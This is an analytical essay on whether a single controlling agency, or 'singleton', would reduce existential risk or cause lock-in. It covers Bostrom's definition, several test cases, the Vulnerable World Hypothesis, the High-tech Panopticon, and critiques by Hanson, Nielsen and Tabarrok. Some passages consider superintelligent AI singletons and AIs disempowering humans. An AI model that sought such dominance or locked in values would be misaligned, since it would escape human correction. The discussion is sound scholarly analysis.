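# The benevolent singleton: would a single controlling agent reduce existential risk or create lock-in?

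## What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a world government, a dictator, an artificial intelligence, or a code of conduct that everybody follows and enforces. Without rivals, it could stop arms races and dangerous inventions that no state today can stop alone. But if it turned out badly, nobody outside it could overrule or replace it, and its mistakes could become permanent.

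Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the damage must be permanent, he classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable. It would be extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. He classes a stable and repressive world government as an existential risk, along with nuclear war. A singleton could therefore protect people against existential risks or be one itself.

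Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or rulers become fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct them. It does harm even when the values seem fine to the people who fix them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, which would have preserved moral defects that many people at the time did not recognize.

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, like today's, in which there are several independent powers at the top level and none can overrule all the others. A power that wanted to end it would need a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defined this in 2014 as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for "complete world domination", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from his definition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023)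 uses a stricter one, which requires the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Under either definition, a power could hold the advantage and never use it, in which case there would be no singleton.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition requires only the ability to do these things, so an agency that never levied a tax would still be a singleton if it could levy one and nobody could stop it.

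Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a personal blog post, argues that "any threat" is too strong if taken literally. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. If every possible agency faces at least one such threat, no singleton can exist. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a possible example, a hypothetical vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. No government could do anything about it. The easy repair is to read "threats" as challenges from other agents, such as rebels, rival states or competing machines, and exclude physical events. This loses little, since supremacy is a relation to other agents.

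Many kinds of entity could hold these powers. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, if the machine were powerful enough that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Bostrom adds the case of an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, which then dominates the world.

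Bostrom's other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. The values would have to be of the right sort, because two cultures that each prize their own glory above everything have the same value in a sense, but still have good reason to fight.

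The self-enforcing moral code works through incentives. For example, it might tell its followers to favour one another. Early adopters may join out of conviction. Once enough agents have joined, and provided that they can monitor one another and enforce compliance, outsiders are at a disadvantage and join out of self-interest. Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society, which a universal rule against piracy would not do. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the same requirement more loosely, as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent".

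Bostrom argues that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. It need not be intrusive either. A superintelligent machine might make itself almost undetectable in daily life and only enforce certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security. It might even increase the diversity of the society under it, if that helped with its goals. Bostrom regards rigidity, inefficiency and the urge to micromanage as features of large human bureaucracies that some possible singletons would share and others would not. The reference entry *Singleton* on the discussion site LessWrong adds that the diverse forms of organisation inside a singleton would operate within strict limits, which the singleton guarantees.

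A restrained singleton is possible but not necessarily likely, and its restraint would last only as long as the agency, or whoever controls it, wanted it to.

A world government is thus one type of singleton among many. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi defines world government by extending Max Weber's definition of the state to all of human civilisation. Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical violence in a territory. Bostrom's singleton needs no claim to legitimacy and no offices, and one based on shared values may not even need violence. All his singletons can solve global coordination problems, which independent powers would be better off solving together but may fail to solve because each follows its own interest.

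### Six cases

For practical purposes, a proposed order is a singleton if no other agency could defy its strongest agency on an important matter and get away with it. The strongest agency must also be able to stop a rival with that power from arising, and to settle large matters like tax and territory if it chose to.

The United Nations is far from being a singleton. Bostrom ranks it and the League of Nations as the two most ambitious efforts so far to institute limited forms of world government. But Assadi observes that global institutions generally cannot use force against states that defy them, and rely on weaker inducements such as aid and access to markets. The United Nations cannot tax any country's citizens, and each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself. Global organisations that could enforce their decisions directly would, however,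 have become a world government, according to Assadi.

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not control the world. The Soviet Union kept its government, its army and its hold on Eastern Europe, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. A supremacy that a rival can end within four years is not what Bostrom describes. It is harder to say whether the United States could have founded a singleton and chose not to. Readers debated this in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, much of its army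 and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer added that the bombers would have had to get past a pretty good air defence, and guessed that Stalin would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

JoshuaFox and Lumifer both conceded that nobody can settle a dispute about a war that did not happen. Lumifer seems to have the stronger case, though, because, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, domination may require much more than the threat of destruction, perhaps including safety from future attacks as well as present ones. Destroying several cities does not give the attacker control of a country of that size. Even if JoshuaFox is right, the United States had only the means to create a singleton in those years, and the world stayed multipolar because the United States did not use them.

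Two superpowers with secure nuclear forces also make a multipolar world, even if they are far stronger than everyone else, because each can destroy the other and neither can give the other orders. Recent writing on AI and military power puts the threshold in the same place. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) separates two tiers of advantage. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure might bring sweeping advantages but leave that state's nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" on power would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. Only the second could make a singleton. Wealth is a poor guide to which tier a country has reached.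 Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

Even if the two superpowers rule the world together, they are not a singleton. Many powerful agents, whether states or machines, can shut everyone else out of power without forming one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that no single human or human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still disempowered. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative blog essay, reserves the word "singleton" for a future in which one AI controls everything, and contrasts this with futures in which several AIs hold one another in some kind of equilibrium. People could fare as badly under several such AIs as under one, so a proposal that avoids a singleton may still leave them disempowered.

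Treaties are less clear-cut. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) proposes a treaty to halt AI development before anyone creates a superintelligence. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research, and violators could face measures ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. Scher draws on research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published an example of such an agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Such a treaty would be severe, but the world would still be multipolar, because the treaty would govern only one activity. The signatories would keep their own taxes, borders and armies, and if a great power broke the terms, other powers would have to decide whether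 to punish it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* also classifies a world as multipolar if treaties prevent every agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, though it allows that a singleton could still form later.

However, the treaty could become a singleton in two ways. The international body could have forces of its own that no signatory could resist. It would then meet Assadi's condition for a world government, and its founders would have to trust it to stay within its remit. Alternatively, the treaty could be so broad, and staying out of it so disadvantageous, that it steered world society as a whole, like a legal version of Bostrom's moral code. That would require reliable monitoring, and Scher acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

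Bostrom says that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, because it would then be one power among several at the top level. A world federation whose space colonies answered to it would count. It could be a singleton for a thousand years and then stop being one when its emigrants grew strong enough to refuse its orders. Bostrom also says that many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to have any causal contact.

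The last case is an AI that enforces only a few background rules. Bostrom counts it as a singleton, since it is his own undetectable machine. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, the commenter Sebastian_Hagen described a version that would let human development continue normally except for blocking existential catastrophes. Such an AI has both of Bostrom's powers if it could control everything but limits itself to a few rules. If it can only enforce those rules, it lacks control over the major features of its domain, and somebody else might be able to switch it off. Another commenter, diegocaleiro, would have let the word cover an agency able to counter certain evolutionary pressures and nothing more. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a singleton with so limited a capacity would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. Bostrom's text supports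 Christiano's view, since it requires control over the major features of the domain. Whether a proposed "minimal" AI guardian counts as a singleton therefore depends on whether its limits lie in its abilities or only in its goals.

The test gives no clear answer for some political orders, and Assadi offers a historical example. The United States was governed under the Articles of Confederation from 1781 to 1789, and Assadi cannot tell whether it was then one state or many by Weber's definition. Bostrom's criteria do not settle the question either. Congress could ask the states for money but could not levy taxes, which suggests many states. Yet it governed western lands that the states had ceded, so it had some of the control over territory that Bostrom mentions. A similar confederation on a world scale could be classed as a weak world government or as strong cooperation among independent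 states. More facts about the confederation might not settle which, because the boundary between the two is itself unclear. In practice, one would want to know whether such an arrangement was becoming more or less centralized. The American one was replaced within a decade by a federal government that could tax.

### The singleton hypothesis

The definition of a singleton is separate from the singleton hypothesis, which is the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

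He starts with history. Humans lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added multinational organisations, regional alliances and structures of international governance. If this trend is extrapolated, it ends in a single unit. Assadi draws a parallel with biology, where the most complex organisms were at first single cells, then simple multicellular creatures such as sponges, then organisms with differentiated parts, then animals that live in packs and colonies.

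Bostrom's other reason is that technology might make a singleton easier to create. He lists better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communications and artificial intelligence. He concedes that some inventions may have the opposite effect. Wider use of cryptography, for example, may make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong centralised control. He also thinks that a singleton could arise from a runaway technological lead, or from support that grows as the dangers of failing to coordinate become more obvious.

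Assadi answers the historical argument by noting that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that no organism has included all of life, at least since life's very beginning. Many entities have competed throughout human and pre-human history.

The historical record is weak evidence either way. The trend towards larger units may not continue until only one is left. Each earlier merger left the larger unit with neighbours, and rivalry with neighbours is a plausible reason why units kept growing. A merger of everybody would have no such pressure behind it, so the trend could stop at two or three great blocs. The fact that no such merger has ever happened is also weak evidence because, as Assadi points out, the technology to create a world government capable of solving global coordination problems did not exist for most of history. The argument therefore rests mostly on new technologies,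 and on Bostrom's own account they do not all make a singleton more likely. "More likely than not" is a reasonable opinion to hold on this evidence, but a much lower estimate is also reasonable.

The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the prediction would come true if advanced cultures merely converged on the same values, without a world state. It is also unclear how long a singleton must last. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years before dissolving into competing successors, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth has left to support life. On a strict reading of Bostrom's first power, it might never have been a singleton, because it eventually failed to prevent an internal threat, and people living in its first century would have had no sure way to tell whether it was one.

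Whether a singleton will form and whether one would be desirable are separate questions. Singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", in Bostrom's words, and LessWrong's entry notes that one might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. Bostrom adds that if the costs and risks of creating a singleton outweigh the benefits, enlightened resistance may make one less likely to form. His argument for wanting a good singleton starts from coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top, and it does not depend on the trend towards a singleton.

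## Which dangerous technologies would require one

Some inventions might be too dangerous for a world of independent powers. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

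His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret, and other physicists would have discovered it eventually. Governments could have closed physics departments and, after the first cities burned, confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and face execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version,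 factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly the condition of the world today, and he defines it by three features:

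- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
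- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, so 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is also far beyond anything on record. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

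Devastation on this scale would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophes, but he deliberately sets the bar lower because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. People who value national sovereignty, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust with survivors. Humanity could probably recover from the loss of 1.2 billion people, but it might never recover from a bad singleton. So even if the hypothesis is true and a singleton would prevent the devastation, the singleton could still increase existential risk overall.

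Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls its rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without arguing for it. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, since both are about every technology that people might ever reach.

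Experts might not see a black ball coming. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium, each grain with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen says he has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, the inhabitants would have been in a vulnerable world all along, with every reason to believe it was a friendly one. The example is a good reason not to take comfort from a safe record, but it doesn't show how likely our own world is to be vulnerable.

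### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities might survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. Bombs could also destroy civilisation if hundreds of people who had never met each destroyed a city, for reasons ranging from ideology and revenge to extortion, delusion and curiosity. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

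To counter this danger, states would need to monitor people closely enough to stop anybody who began preparing an attack. If one state refused, attackers could work from its territory, so somebody would also need the power to compel that state.

In a "safe first strike" (Type-2a), the danger comes from a few powerful actors who have good reasons to do something enormously destructive. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Many strategists think the standoff stayed stable because each side could still retaliate after an attack, above all from submarines the enemy could not find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one explosion could destroy many more of the enemy's weapons, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would then survive relatively unscathed. Each side would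 have reason to attack simply because it feared the other was about to.

Better domestic policing does not help when states themselves are the danger. It could even increase the danger, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. A global authority, however, could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Races to develop a dangerous technology, including AI, can have the same structure, and the next section covers them.

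"Worse global warming" (Type-2b) involves a great many actors, none of whom could do much harm alone. Suppose greenhouse gases were going to warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, fossil fuels were cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy was harder to develop. Each driver and factory would still gain by burning fuel, and each country would still gain by leaving the sacrifices to others. A global authority could make every country do its part. It would not need to watch everybody, because emissions take time to build up, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few go unpunished. Surveillance would matter only in special cases, such as an invention that allowed criminal organisations to grow far larger and do far more damage.

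Finally, a technology might carry a hidden risk, and people could destroy civilisation by accident (Type-0). Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's lithium isotopes would not contribute. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had calculated that it would not. They were right, but Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the atmospheric one. His purest example of an accident is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter. Physicists' analysis gives this a completely negligible chance, but the analysis could be flawed.

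In an accident of this kind, everybody involved would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. A world authority could easily share that belief. It would help mainly after somebody had discovered the danger, when it could stop less cautious teams from carrying on. It would also reduce the number of people who could make the mistake. If a hundred laboratories each decide independently whether an experiment is safe, the chance that at least one will be too optimistic is higher.

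| Vulnerability | Example | Source of the danger | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups who want to destroy | Necessary | Necessary if any state will not police its own territory |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors with strong incentives | Little use, and could do harm | Necessary |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Many actors who each do slight damage | Usually unnecessary | Necessary |
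| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | An honest mistake about the risk | Does not address the cause | Does not address the cause, but could restrain others after a warning |

### Why weaker measures fall short

Both remedies are drastic, so Bostrom first considers several milder ones. Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. It makes more sense to slow down particular technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. For example, he would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. But this only delays the danger, which does not solve the problem if the protective technology is much harder to develop than the destructive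 one.

Changing what people want could also help. This works best against a "safe first strike", where only a few governments would have to change. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear. It works badly against "easy nukes", where Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

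He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. If it lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, he treats one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone as about equally likely numbers. The range from a million to 8.3 billion spans about 3.9 powers of ten. If there were half as many attackers, each would have to kill twice as many people to cause the same total damage, and a factor of two covers only 0.3 of a power of ten. Halving the number of attackers would therefore make a difference in about 0.3/3.9 of the range, or 8 per cent, which is in the middle of his estimate.

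This calculation assumes just enough attackers to reach the threshold with the weakest weapon in the range, or about 1,250 people who each kill a million. Bostrom suggests elsewhere in the paper that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would now be at least 8,300 people. If all of them succeeded, half that number would still be enough to cause devastation. But if only ten people had both the wish and the ability, halving the number would help considerably more than he estimates. His figure is therefore best taken as an illustration. It is a strong argument against relying on education or mental health care to stop a weapon that anybody can make, but a weaker one when only a few specialists can make the weapon. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that laboratories could screen their staff during the first few years after a dangerous discovery.

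Changing people's motives also does little against "worse global warming". Suppose a harmful action saves each person some fraction of their income. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world's population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt half of them, the change would prevent disaster only when the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent.

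Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught or killed. Secrecy fails because other scientists can make the same discovery independently. Restricting materials can work very well, as it has so far for nuclear weapons. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb was alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium, but plutonium is hard to make or buy. Restricting materials would not work if the bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery. These measures may be enough for many dangerous technologies, including some that already exist, but none is enough for every technology. Bostrom is looking for a general solution because nobody knows which technology will be discovered next.

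### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates how intensive policing could become with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems classify what the wearer is doing with their hands and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and other people and AI systems watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers how people could use such a system.

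He calculates that continuous monitoring of the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For 8.3 billion people, that is now about $1.16 trillion a year. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts nominal world GDP at $123.6 trillion, so the share would be 0.94 per cent. Using the Census Bureau's population figure of 8.2 billion, from *World Population Day* (2026), gives 0.93 per cent. The claim is correct, but only just, since the cost would reach 1 per cent at $149 per person.

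The share is smaller at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the United States produced 14.6 per cent of world GDP on this measure in 2025. Voronoi gives American GDP as $31.8 trillion, which implies a world total of roughly $218 trillion. The Panopticon would cost about 0.5 per cent of that. The nominal figure is probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which trade at world prices, while the adjusted figure suits officers' wages better.

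However, the $140 is an assumption about a future price, and nobody has costed a working system. The cost would depend heavily on the number of false alarms. If each person set off one a week and an officer spent five minutes on it, the world would need about 18 million full-time officers. False alarms would also harm innocent people. Bostrom mentions a cruder alternative, in which the state locks up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1 per cent, that would mean 99 innocent prisoners for every real plotter. He expects the public would support such a ratio after losing a few great cities.

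Nielsen regards the Panopticon as an extreme solution and suspects there are others, but he asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He suggests research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate. Neither has a design, and Nielsen's evidence is limited because companies that answer to courts and compete for customers may behave well for reasons that would not apply to a world authority.

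### Whether this amounts to a singleton

Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not judge whether they would be desirable overall, and says almost nothing about their potential downsides, which he considers already well known.

The capacity he supports is also narrow. Police would need to suppress, with extreme reliability, only those activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Global institutions would need to make states cooperate only on preventing wars between great powers, suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulating the most dangerous technologies and managing the worst environmental problems.

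A narrow purpose does not necessarily mean limited power, though. If the only danger were "easy nukes", a singleton might not be necessary. The world could remain multipolar, with each state keeping its own people under very heavy surveillance. This would last only as long as every state cooperated. Bostrom argues that if one malicious use could kill billions, even one state's refusal, perhaps on constitutional privacy grounds, would be unacceptable. A coalition of great powers could perhaps force a small country to comply, but nobody today could force the United States, Russia or China to do so.

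A "safe first strike" raises the same problem directly, because someone must restrain the great powers themselves. An institution that could disarm them against their will and keep them disarmed would have no equal. It could probably also impose taxes and redraw borders, whatever its charter said. By the test in the previous section, it would be a singleton. Bostrom does not use the word here, but he says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He adds in a note that if one actor had such an advantage, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist.

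States could instead disarm by treaty and keep the right to leave. That would not be a singleton, and it might work for a long time, but it would not give the near-certain protection he asks for. A proposal for complete protection against any possible black ball is therefore, in practice, a proposal for a singleton, though a proposal for protection against a particular technology usually is not.

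### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis," a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He objects to Bostrom's decision to leave out the downsides of governance. He argues that scholars have long known that more governance has both advantages and disadvantages, so anyone who looks for new advantages should also look for new disadvantages. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the paper as a complete argument for a singleton, though Bostrom warns against using it that way.

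Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, computer hacking or similar technologies allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as people often say. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that an individual working alone could not kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who in 2018 compared weapons by an index of theoretical lethality. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. A reader commented that this comparison leaves out theft, since a thief does not pay what the weapon cost to develop.

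These observations are several years old, and we can't infer much about pathogens or software from a comparison of weapons by cost. The observations are evidence against the idea that the world is steadily approaching an "easy nukes" scenario. They are weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could break the trend suddenly. For example, nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from pre-1933 data on explosives.

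Overcoming Bias also applies the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" to policy about the future. Hanson fears that people will reason badly if they concentrate on extreme and unlikely scenarios, since it is very hard to weigh those that favour more governance against those that favour less. The difficulty is real and applies to both sides, since permanent world tyranny is also an extreme scenario. But ignoring all such scenarios would leave humanity exposed to whichever of them is real. Hanson concludes that people should prioritise improving the quality of governance, so that they can have its benefits without its drawbacks.

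### Whether progress would supply an antidote

Maxwell Tabarrok accepts for the sake of argument that the urn of possible inventions contains black balls, but argues that faster and broader technological progress could be the best protection. Many dangers have more than one antidote. Strict control of laboratories could prevent bioterrorism, but so could cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger human immune systems. Progress also makes societies richer, so they can afford more safety. If every black ball has an antidote in the urn, he wants as many people as possible drawing at once, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or with it.

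The direction of this effect is right, but the effect is small unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. If an urn of 100 balls contains one danger and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the danger comes first 50 per cent of the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls come out together about 9 per cent of the time, and the danger still comes first about 45 per cent of the time. For handfuls of *k* balls from an urn of *n*, the probability that the danger comes first is (*n* − *k*) / 2(*n* − 1), so people would have to draw about half the urn at once to reduce it to 25 per cent. If a danger that came first always caused immediate ruin, the chance of surviving ten such pairs in Tabarrok's own model would be roughly one in 400 when drawing ten at a time, compared with one in 1,000 when drawing singly.

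His argument about speed is better. Faster progress shortens the wait for an antidote, which helps if there is some time between the discovery of a danger and the disaster. For example, if a new weapon brings a 2 per cent risk of devastation each year, civilisation has a 67 per cent chance of surviving the 20 years it takes to develop an antidote. Doubling the speed of progress would cut the wait to 10 years and raise the chance to 82 per cent. Bostrom agrees that even a month's delay could matter when a technology carries a risk every month until defences are ready. But if a pathogen recipe led to disaster within weeks, doubling the speed of research would hardly help. Faster research also leaves less time for negotiations and new institutions, which would matter if societies tend to get better at handling dangerous inventions over time.

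The argument depends on there being an antidote. Tabarrok assumes that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe, so only the order of discovery is dangerous. Bostrom thinks that destruction may keep its advantage over defence even when technology is fully developed, and that there may never be a real defence against nuclear weapons. Destroying something is often easier than protecting it, because an attacker needs to hit only one city while a defence has to cover all of them. Nielsen partly supports Tabarrok by pointing out that no technology is dangerous in isolation. Fire is less of a threat to people who have fire-retardant materials and fire brigades, and whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters. This makes antidotes plausible in many cases but doesn't guarantee one in every case.

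Tabarrok also doubts that governments could accurately identify the dangerous technologies. Rules against a technology may slow its antidotes too, and the people who obey them may be the ones who would have done least harm. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, but probably not North Korea. This is a serious objection to a ban that only some countries enforce, but a less serious one to a singleton's ban, which could be enforced everywhere. If a singleton banned the wrong thing, however, nobody would be outside its control to develop the antidote.

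### Whether the world could wait

Bostrom argues that even people who take the hypothesis seriously may not have enough time if they wait for a specific danger to appear before acting. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could annihilate them. Getting rid of most of those weapons would have greatly reduced the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort led to only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that countries dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol. But states generally need years to negotiate an agreement and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country has joined, another may have changed its mind.

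A surveillance system would also take many years to build and make reliable, but the warning time could be only days or hours. For example, a scientific journal might publish a result, and a blogger might work out how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. The destruction could even begin before any effective warning, if people denied the danger or if governments could not explain it without revealing the method.

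He therefore suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could use against its people. But he argues that building it carefully in calm times might keep frightened governments from rushing to build a worse one during a crisis, and so might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism.

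The timing argument is strongest for a weapon that people can make quickly from common materials. It is much weaker for something like "worse global warming", where the damage builds up over decades, unless there is a long delay before anyone notices. It also creates a political difficulty, because the cases in which the system would have to exist beforehand are the ones with little or no warning. Bostrom expects strong public support for extreme surveillance after several cities have been destroyed, and says that without such clear evidence the will to act may never appear. To get the system built in time, its supporters would mostly have to persuade people with the abstract urn argument or impose the system on them.

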